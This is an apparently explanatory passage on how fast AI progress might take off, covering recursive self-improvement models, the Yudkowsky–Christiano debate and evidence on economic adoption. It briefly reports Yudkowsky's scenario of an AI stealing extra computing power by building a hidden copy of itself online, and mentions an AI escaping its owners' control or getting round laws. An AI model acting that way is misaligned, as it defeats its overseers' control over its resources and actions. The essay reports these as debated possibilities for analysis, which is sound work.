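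Discovering a missing mechanism would not by itself make AI jump, because the mechanism might be weak at first. Nuclear weapons jumped because fission releases so much energy that even a very inefficient bomb was more powerful than any earlier explosive. The Hiroshima bomb split less than 2 per cent of its uranium and was still thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. For AI to jump in the same way, a crude first version of the new mechanism would have to beat the best existing systems at most intellectual work, even those with years of refinement and far more computing power.

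The ceramic superconductors show that new physics can start with a smaller jump. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 two researchers found a material that superconducted at around that temperature, from a class that nobody had expected to superconduct so well. The discovery won them a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The big jump came the following year, when a related material superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. If a new kind of AI developed like this, an earlier, weaker version would give people some warning, but they might have only about a year to act on it.

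## Whether AI that improves AI crosses a sharp threshold

Unlike a better aeroplane, a better AI could help to design its successor. That successor would be better still at the same work and could speed up the next round. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. If he was right, AI progress could jump even if there is no core of generality and many developers are competing.

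Other technologies have weaker versions of this loop. Engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that on a loose definition almost any technology contributes to its own improvement. The help is usually too weak to keep progress going by itself. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, even though the later researchers had far better computers. Computers made each engineer more productive, but the industry still had to find more engineers, a role AI might eventually fill.

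Yudkowsky adds that people have no experience of improving themselves in this way. A human researcher can't read her own source code, or make copies of herself and try out changes on them.

### A chain reaction in numbers

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work like that, and gave the example of nuclear reactors. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. He said there was a huge gap in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and a factor of 1.001. The table shows what happens to a reaction that starts at size 1.

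| Generations | Factor 0.999 | Factor 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

The two reactions are still about the same size after 100 generations, but after 10,000, one has practically died out and the other has grown 22,000-fold.

Whether this is sudden depends on how long a generation lasts. In an atomic bomb, a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so 10,000 generations take about a tenth of a millisecond. If an AI company needs six months to turn one model into the next, 10,000 generations take 5,000 years. If an AI can improve itself once an hour, they take about fourteen months, and if it can improve itself once a second, less than three hours.

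The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, reached a neutron multiplication factor of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds or even minutes after the atom splits. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, the power would have doubled in about a second, too fast for anyone to control by hand. In AI, training runs and experiments may cause a similar delay, since an improvement can't contribute to the next one until they finish.

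The physicists in Chicago also had warning that they were nearing the threshold. Below it, a pile of uranium multiplies neutrons that reach it from outside. One outside neutron leads to a total of 2 neutrons if the factor is 0.5, to 10 if it is 0.9, and to 1,000 if it is 0.999. By measuring this multiplication as the pile grew, they could predict how many layers of uranium and graphite they would need. AI should likewise amplify human research more and more as it approaches the feedback threshold, which corresponds to a factor of 1.

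But the physicists added uranium in small steps. If a single discovery took AI's factor from 0.5 to 1.5, there would be no gradual approach to measure. Yudkowsky's analogy shows that a small change in a feedback loop can eventually have an enormous effect. It supports predictions of a sudden takeoff only if the factor rises well above 1 in one step or generations are very short, and it gives no reason to expect either condition.

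### The crossover from human to AI research

Christiano thinks about self-improvement by adding human and AI research together, much as the slow takeoff example adds human and AI output. Suppose people contribute one unit of research effort every year, while AI contributes an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its contribution each year after that.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth on the year before |
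|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

Growth keeps rising towards 100 per cent a year, the rate at which AI's contribution grows. It doesn't jump in year 4, when AI's contribution equals that of people. If AI's contribution doubled every week instead, it would go from an eighth of the human effort to four times the human effort in five weeks.

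Christiano sees no reason to expect weekly doublings at this stage, since his argument about fooming implies that a slower AI would already have overtaken people. He compares this to human culture, which he thinks overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. He guessed that the first doubling would take about a year, and he expects later ones to come faster. Once AI makes the whole field twice as fast, he said, doubling the speed again might take six months, then three months, and so on. If the intervals keep halving, those after the first doubling add up to only a year, so even his gradual path could become extremely fast.

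Yudkowsky interpreted the human example differently. People took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre improvements in their ways of thinking to building primitive AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards. By analogy, he said, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it. He also asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been just as fast as natural selection.

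Nobody can date that moment, which weakens Christiano's comparison. But Yudkowsky also needs an argument for his figure of a month. Humans looked fast next to evolution because a person can learn something in an afternoon, while a gene takes many generations to spread. AI first contributed to projects that people planned, on machines that people ran, so its contributions started at the speed of human research. They could exceed that speed if AI took over the whole process.

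The simple addition in the table also assumes that AI and people can replace each other. Suppose instead that every project needs a fixed set of tasks, and that AI does some of them instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research goes twice as fast when AI can do half the work, ten times as fast at 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Automating the last 1 per cent would then speed up research more than automating the first 99 per cent.

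Christiano doubts that people will hold up research in this way. He expects that people will be adding only a little to a process by the time they leave it entirely, so their departure will make little difference. Yudkowsky replied that this is not how horses left transport or how people left Go. Chess fits Christiano's description better, since people working with computers could beat computers alone for some years after Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. AI research probably includes some tasks like chess and some like Go.

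Christiano does think a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started. Yudkowsky asked whether ordinary delays would make the prediction fail, for example if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the speed of the whole field, including its real bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if people always held it back.

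In a 2022 exchange with Nate Soares, Christiano said he did not consider a factor of 1 an important threshold. He expected AI to pass it well before takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards. He also expected AI to become good at AI research at about the same time as at other work. Soares replied that his expectation of a jump did not depend much on self-improvement. He thought AI might cross some other threshold first, as humans had.

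### When each improvement makes the next one easier

In 2021 Christiano proposed measuring AI progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant. The measure has since become the starting point for most mathematical models of self-improvement. Economists call the quantity algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the computing power. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

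The standard growth equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. If *A* is efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

yearly improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down as efficiency rises.

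*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how this changes when AI does the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then the amount of computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If the ratio λ/β is greater than 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, even with no new chips. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

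In the examples below, λ is 1, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| β | Returns to research | Time for the second doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 months | 3.3 years |

Whether returns are above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run, but crossing that threshold need not feel like a jump. Observers would struggle to tell from the second doubling which side they were on, and the difference would become obvious only after several more doublings.

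On paper, efficiency becomes infinite within eight years in the second-to-last row and within three and a half years in the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a sign that the equation must fail before then, and shows that efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each round of AI improving AI shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months and squares the ability of the last, so that ability goes 2, 4, 16, 256. This is faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date. Once developers can't shorten the generations any further, the most explosive phase would probably end.

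Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result using a factor more similar to the neutron factor. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the factor is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Just above 1, it grows so slowly that it looks like ordinary acceleration. Extra money and researchers can speed up progress without changing the factor, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold.

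The length of the development cycle also limits how fast progress can accelerate. With a factor of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however much research goes on. With a factor of 1.1, doubling would take more than three and a half years. A takeoff within days would therefore need much shorter cycles than AI companies have now, or an enormous factor.

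Burtsev also simulated loops of different strengths. He placed AGI and an AI far beyond human ability at fixed points on a scale. Without feedback, AI took 72 years to get from the first point to the second. With progressively stronger feedback, it took 53 years, 12 years, under three years and under six months. He chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to forecast. In the 12-year case, the factor rose above 1 only temporarily and fell back before AGI. The outcomes don't divide neatly into slow ones below the threshold and sudden ones above it.

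Burtsev shows that a whole industry can cross the threshold while every company in it remains below. For example, suppose each improvement at one laboratory leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at a rival, and the same is true in reverse. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 others across the two. This would look more like Christiano's industry-wide acceleration than the lone project Yudkowsky describes.

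### Chips, experiments and uneven progress

The growth equation assumes that research is mostly thinking, but AI researchers also run many experiments, which need chips and time. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments.

If AI supplied a hundred times as much thinking but the number of experiments stayed the same, the gain would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. If both matter equally and careful thought can partly make up for missing experiments, research might go ten times as fast. If every idea needs its own experiment, research would hardly speed up. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question using data on AI companies' past spending on staff and computing power, but their results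 were inconclusive.

New methods may also be of little use without bigger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that efficiency had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme version, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more chips than were available, so a burst of good ideas would not help until companies built new data centres. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

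Yudkowsky once sketched a scenario in which an AI gets around the shortage of computing power by stealing more. It builds a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and runs its own experiments. He offered this as one possibility among many. Theft could give an AI more chips than its owners intended, but it would not make a long training run finish early.

AI may speed up only part of its own development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost one unit, and AI makes one steadily cheaper but can't help with the other. The total cost falls from 2 towards 1, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the parts of development AI can't yet improve. They expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster on the same chips.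 They are less hopeful about designing new kinds of model, because testing each idea takes far more resources.

An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. AI might rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. This would be a jump on some measures but not others. It could still lead to a wider jump if the AI discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

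### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated how close AI is to the threshold. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They put returns to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. From past models, they calculate that about 15 per cent more efficiency adds one point to the index.

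On these figures, if one extra point makes AI research 15 per cent more productive, efficiency will eventually be about 15 per cent higher than it would have been, which adds another point. Each point then leads to one more, so the factor is 1. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

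The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point. An average of 15 per cent would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

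Even 9 per cent would mean a strong loop. Each point would lead to a little under 0.6 of another, which would lead to about 0.3 more, and so on. By the arithmetic of the Chicago pile, each point from outside the loop, for instance from new chips, would eventually become about 2.3 points.

The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the returns to research. The table shows the threshold recalculated for three of the estimates of efficiency progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

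| Yearly progress in efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain per point at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3 times (the main estimate) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (a high estimate that includes all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. But if research effort has been growing much faster than threefold, returns are lower and the threshold is higher. There is some sign of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI that writes code for its staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it measures the computing power OpenAI used rather than what it achieved.

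The fourfold gain is also probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because people judge their own productivity badly. In early 2025 the research group METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved greatly since that trial, but self-reports remain unreliable. In METR's own 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

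If staff became four times as productive, research would speed up by less than that, because staff are only part of what research needs. By one estimate, their pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share reflects how much they contribute, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent a point. This would help explain why Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress, despite the productivity gains its staff report.

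Anthropic's other measures have similar limits. Its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI can produce a lot of code without producing better ideas. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research projects. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. This result is a bigger challenge to the view that human judgement will remain a bottleneck. But making one good decision is easier than directing a project for months, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

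In tests of complete tasks, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but they still fail at most complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such tests differ from the real problems of training a large model.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of past predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the study's, because an AI could do all the work of research without making it three times as fast. It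 might cost as much as the people it replaced, or spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

The gain from each point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent gain per point could therefore be much higher than the average of 9 per cent over 16 points. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 1 per cent each, the last eight must have raised it by nearly 18 per cent each to produce a fourfold total gain. That 18 per cent is above the main estimate of the threshold. If the total gain was actually 1.6 times, the same assumption about the first eight points implies that the last eight raised productivity by about 5 per cent each, well below the threshold. Companies could narrow this range by giving some of their research teams a new model a few weeks before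 the others and comparing how much each team achieved.

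## Whether the economy hides, causes or prevents a jump

Even if AI made AI research several times faster, people outside the laboratories might notice little for a while. Yudkowsky expects them to notice almost nothing until it is too late, and he and Christiano spent much of their September 2021 debate on why. Yudkowsky thinks laws and bureaucracy already stop rich countries from using most of the improvements available to them. He said a government that badly wanted growth could let in more immigrants and allow more housing, but both are mostly illegal. An AI that builds houses would face the same rules as a human builder.

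He described an economy that "only rewards amounts of cleverness large enough to bypass bureaucratic structures". His example was digital money. American prosecutors charged the operators of e-gold, an early online currency, in 2007, so a version that worked 10 per cent better would have been no use to anybody. Bitcoin succeeded partly because it had no operator to prosecute. If AI is like this, modest improvements will barely affect world output, and the first large effect will come from an AI that can get round the rules.

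Christiano expects AI's abilities and its economic value to rise together. Yudkowsky asked him where there was room for a general AI revolution without an AI powerful enough to overthrow governments. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and noted that "factories" covers a thousand different things. He accepted that some places would refuse to build, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world refuses open borders, and that its regulators all make the same mistakes.

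Immigration is a poor comparison for most of Christiano's list. If one country allows AI-run factories, it can export their products, and manufacturers elsewhere will have to compete. China, for example, installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and it exports to almost every country. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for housing, which countries can't import on a large scale, and for medicine, where a provider usually needs a licence in the patient's country.

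Human reluctance could also cause a jump, as in Christiano's case of researchers who refuse to use AI and then change their minds. In the earlier table of human and AI research, total effort rises from 3 to 5 in the sixth year if researchers use AI all along. If they start using it only that year, total effort rises from 1, the human contribution, to 5. This second jump would probably be smaller in reality, because AI would have improved more slowly without being used in research.

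Christiano said he had mainly learned from the conversation that Yudkowsky doesn't really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with an AI that earns a lot of money, even if someone could do so with an AI that ends the world. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness would hold back the profitable AI. Yudkowsky replied that the technology was also a reason, citing scaling, the core of generality and the feedback threshold.

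Barriers could keep a powerful AI's predecessors from being profitable, but they can't explain why it would be so much more powerful than those predecessors. If governments dropped their rules, Yudkowsky would still have his technical reasons to expect a jump, though some very lucrative products might come before it. If he is wrong about the technology, the rules might only delay the benefits of steadily improving AI.

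Yudkowsky also expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. He said its makers could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would normally approve it only a few years after the world had ended. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be on the roads already, so the question was whether their makers could add the new technology to them. A company that can update the software in those cars may not have to wait years, unless regulators insist on approving every update.

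### What people would see before a jump

A jump could start in AI itself or in the way people fund, regulate and use it. The table lists the main possibilities and the signs that would probably come first.

| Source | Where it lies | How the jump would happen | Likely signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key insight | AI | Somebody finds a far better method | Perhaps none outside one laboratory, or a weak new system that improves unusually fast |
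| Scaling | AI | Developers suddenly give a system far more computing power | Steady gains from smaller increases, and a large supply of chips or money still unused |
| Feedback | AI | AI takes over more of the work of improving AI | Research speeding up inside AI companies, with little change elsewhere |
| Neglected investment | Economy | A rich organisation enters a field that few people had worked on | Very low spending, and obvious improvements that nobody has tried |
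| Legal barriers | Economy | A government lifts a ban, or an AI gets round it | Systems that do well in trials but that few people are allowed to use |
| Adoption lags | Economy | Many firms finish reorganising at once, or AI starts to install itself | Capable systems and many light users, but little extra output |
| All-or-nothing uses | Economy | AI becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised | Error rates falling steadily while sales stay near zero |

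Trials of new systems would often give earlier warning of a jump than sales would. If a city bans driverless cars, their makers can still count how often the cars crash on a test track. A company that wants an AI to handle its accounts unsupervised can track the AI's mistakes for years before trusting it. A key insight is harder to see coming, because everyone who knows about it may work in the same lab.

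The sources of a jump can also combine. An insight might make AI reliable enough for a previously impossible use just after a new law made that use legal. Someone would then attribute the whole jump to the law if they looked only at the economy, or to the insight if they looked only at the AI.

Slow adoption can hide jumps by spreading them out. In 1892 a town in Indiana got the first automatic telephone exchange, which connected calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, began replacing its operators on a large scale only after the First World War and did not finish until around 1980. Engineers switched all of a town's lines over at once, but towns switched at different times, so the change was sudden in each town and gradual in national figures. AI could spread through the economy firm by firm in the same way, but a software update can also reach every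 customer in the same week.

### Which industries are open to AI

*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* continues the argument industry by industry. Carl Shulman didn't believe that regulation would prevent every big gain. He went through the official figures for US output and found room for big gains in most of the economy.

| Industry | Shulman's rough estimate of its size or of the value at stake | What he thought the rules already allowed |
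|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robotic factories, which companies can build wherever the rules are friendly |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI in sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | About $1 trillion | Systems that take orders and keep track of stock |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | AI at almost every stage of development |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | More robots like those Amazon uses |
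| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Driver assistance, and self-driving cars with accident rates like those of people |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | More efficient ways to build whatever the law permits |

Shulman argued that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could simply relay an AI's advice and serve many more people. Very charismatic chatbots could sell products or coach manual workers through unfamiliar jobs. He thought AI of that quality could more than double US output, even allowing for the Baumol effect, in which industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending.

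This effect could be very strong. Suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy ten times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged. If people buy ten times as much of what AI has made cheaper, total output at the old prices rises by 180 per cent. If they want everything in the same proportions as before, most of the workers AI has freed must move to the industries it hasn't improved, and output rises by only 22 per cent. In that case, AI would have to make more than half of the economy ten times as productive to double total output.

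Yudkowsky similarly argued that Amazon couldn't ship ten times as many parcels just because its warehouses cost a tenth as much to run. Shulman replied that Amazon had increased its sales faster than it had cut its logistics costs, and still had a lot of market share to take. That is a good reason to expect Amazon to grow, but a weaker reason to expect the whole economy to grow, since much of that market share would come from other shops.

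Yudkowsky's main objection was that Shulman's list contained only optimistic considerations, with no guidance on how much to allow for things going wrong. When he applied the same style of reasoning to early 2020, it led him to predict that some country would let companies build vaccine factories long before American regulators approved a vaccine, that a few governments would pay high prices for early doses, and that the results would persuade everyone else. He thought the real world had done much worse.

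The Covid pandemic is a mixed example. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it about eleven months later. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have shortened that time by less than 1 per cent. But eleven months was itself much faster than the roughly four years the mumps vaccine took in the 1960s, which was famously quick. Governments also paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Barriers that had seemed fixed depended partly on how urgently people wanted a vaccine.

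Shulman pointed out that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of industries. He had lost an even-money bet that the United States would control the pandemic, but won one that it would approve and distribute vaccines unusually fast. More importantly, he argued that bad laws and bad management held back earlier technologies too, so a forecast based on their record already allows for these problems. AI would still be enormously valuable after losing the usual share of its potential to them.

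This is a good answer if institutions waste the same share of AI's potential as they did of earlier technologies'. But institutions change slowly, so they may waste more of a technology that improves unusually fast. Yudkowsky said that existing technology would allow new cities with fences and electronic gates where 99 per cent of cars drive themselves, but that nobody had built one.

Shulman expected the boom to be short, with broadly human-level AI leading to an intelligence explosion in less than a year. But he thought less general systems would produce a lot of value before then, and that the economic effect would accelerate as AI got better at managing its own deployment. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about what people would see before AGI arrived than about what it would do.

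Evidence from self-driving cars has since partly supported both of them. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, provided about 14 million trips in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2024. Regulators in several American cities had allowed its cars to carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, as Shulman would have expected, while New York State still required a human driver. But Waymo's trips for the whole year equalled less than 2 per cent of the roughly one billion trips Americans make in a single day. Regulation partly explains this small share, but Waymo also had to build its fleet and prepare for each new city.

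### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the outside world will set the pace of AI's effects. They argued this in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and answered common misunderstandings of it in a guide that September. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a new model in an afternoon, but a hospital may need years to settle who is responsible when an AI gets a diagnosis wrong. As an example of the last stage going badly, they cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century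 technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they told new sympathisers that they might not have understood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, because they think an AI can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design.

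Yudkowsky believes in many of the same obstacles, but he thinks they will hold only until an AI is powerful enough to ignore them, while Narayanan and Kapoor think many of them will continue to hold. Part of the disagreement is about whether an AI will need anyone's permission. A licensing law can stop a company from selling an AI doctor, but it can't stop an AI that has escaped its owners' control, and it probably won't stop a criminal. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence that AI's benefits will arrive gradually than that its dangers will.

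*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A gradual start is consistent with the normal-technology view, and we would also expect one if AI were still too weak to get past the obstacles.

AI might also remove some of the obstacles. A company that adopts computers needs technicians, security experts and specialised software, as Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out. An AGI could do all of that work, starting the day after the company signed a contract, and could plan how to train the staff. This would shorten the third stage and part of the fourth. It would do much less to remove legal obstacles, and *My AI Opinions* describes regulation as a very strong reason to expect a longer delay.

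Human bottlenecks could limit the whole economy as well as AI research. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum post about an economist's doubts that AI will bring rapid growth, extends the argument to every step from an idea to mass production. One reader replied that growth could come from the chip industry even if productivity stagnated in all the big sectors Dourado mentions. On that view, computing power might eventually matter more to growth than the number of people.

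Adoption of AI can also jump without a jump in its abilities. OpenAI had offered reasoning models for nearly a year before GPT-5, but Narayanan and Kapoor say hardly anyone used them. GPT-5 decides for itself when to reason for longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that within days of its release the share of free users who used reasoning each day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and the share among subscribers to the basic paid plan rose from 7 to 24 per cent. The obstacle had been a menu that most people never opened, and OpenAI removed it for everyone at once.

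### A jump inside the AI companies

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan tried to find evidence that would change their minds. Narayanan argues that progress is limited by how quickly developers can improve products through real use. An AI that books travel has to make mistakes in real conditions before its developers can correct them. Collecting those mistakes takes time, and few customers want to use a product that might make them miss a flight.

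Cotra asked what would happen if AI could learn mainly from games, computer code and simulations, then apply what it learned to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. She also asked about an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, but only by checking everything three times, which made it too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no sign that developers could achieve such reliability just by using more computing power.

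Narayanan emphasizes the consequences of errors. A research assistant's report can be useful even if it contains a mistake, because the reader can correct it, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money. This helps explain why AI can do well on tests and still be hard to use at work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the related claim that the tasks easiest to turn into a test are the least like real professional work. In programming, for instance, AI excels at self-contained problems, but its effect on everyday software engineering has been harder to measure.

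Cotra worries most that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI. AI would then have little effect on everyone else for a few years, after which large effects would arrive close together. She said she and Narayanan were asking very different questions. He was asking how long AI would take to reach the most cautious employers, such as hospitals and law firms, while she was asking where AI might first have explosive consequences, possibly caused by people ignoring the law.

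She then asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see exactly how AI companies use their own systems, and that they saw AI reach the level of a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move large amounts of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He added that such openness would itself make progress more gradual for everyone else, because they could see it coming. Anthropic's estimates of staff productivity are a small part of what Cotra had in mind, but outsiders can't learn from them how much authority the company gives its AI.

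Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting enough warning. He thinks that progress is gradual by default, that researchers can make it more gradual by measuring the right things, and that without gradual progress, arguing for costly precautions would be like warning that aliens might land tomorrow. The third reason concerns what governments can justify to voters, and the difficulty that sudden progress would create for policymakers doesn't make it less likely.

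### Adoption and growth since 2024

Many people now use AI, but they mostly use it lightly. In a presentation on the normal-technology view, Narayanan notes that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, total output would rise by between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In autumn 2023 just under 4 per cent had used it to produce goods or services, and by August 2025 nearly 10 per cent had. The bureau then widened its question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18 per cent by the end of the year. That was the steepest rise in the survey, but most of it probably came from the new wording rather than from firms using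 AI more.

Even where people use AI often, the gains can be hard to find in their pay or hours. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard published a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but when the economists compared the answers with official records, they found practically no effect on earnings or hours worked. The data ended in 2024, so the study covers much weaker systems than the ones people use now.

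National statistics for 2025 don't show a takeoff either. The US economy grew by a little over 2 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent the year before, and world growth stayed near its usual rate of about 3 per cent. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of more than 4 per cent for two quarters in the middle of the year, which some economists saw as the first effects of AI. But quarterly figures often swing this much, and productivity had grown about as fast in one quarter of 2023, when very few firms used AI.

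AI did affect output through investment. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4 per cent of the economy. He warned that growth without it would not have been close to zero, since some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses. The United States also imported much of the equipment, which reduces the net contribution to its output. Still, building data centres was adding to growth before the use of AI had clearly made the economy more productive.

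In 2021 Christiano expected investment to rise rapidly, while Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep it from producing much growth, though he allowed that spending on such a scale could itself add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. The investment boom fits Christiano's forecast better. But it is a weak test of whether AI's abilities and usefulness rise together, because investors were paying for what they hoped AI would do later.

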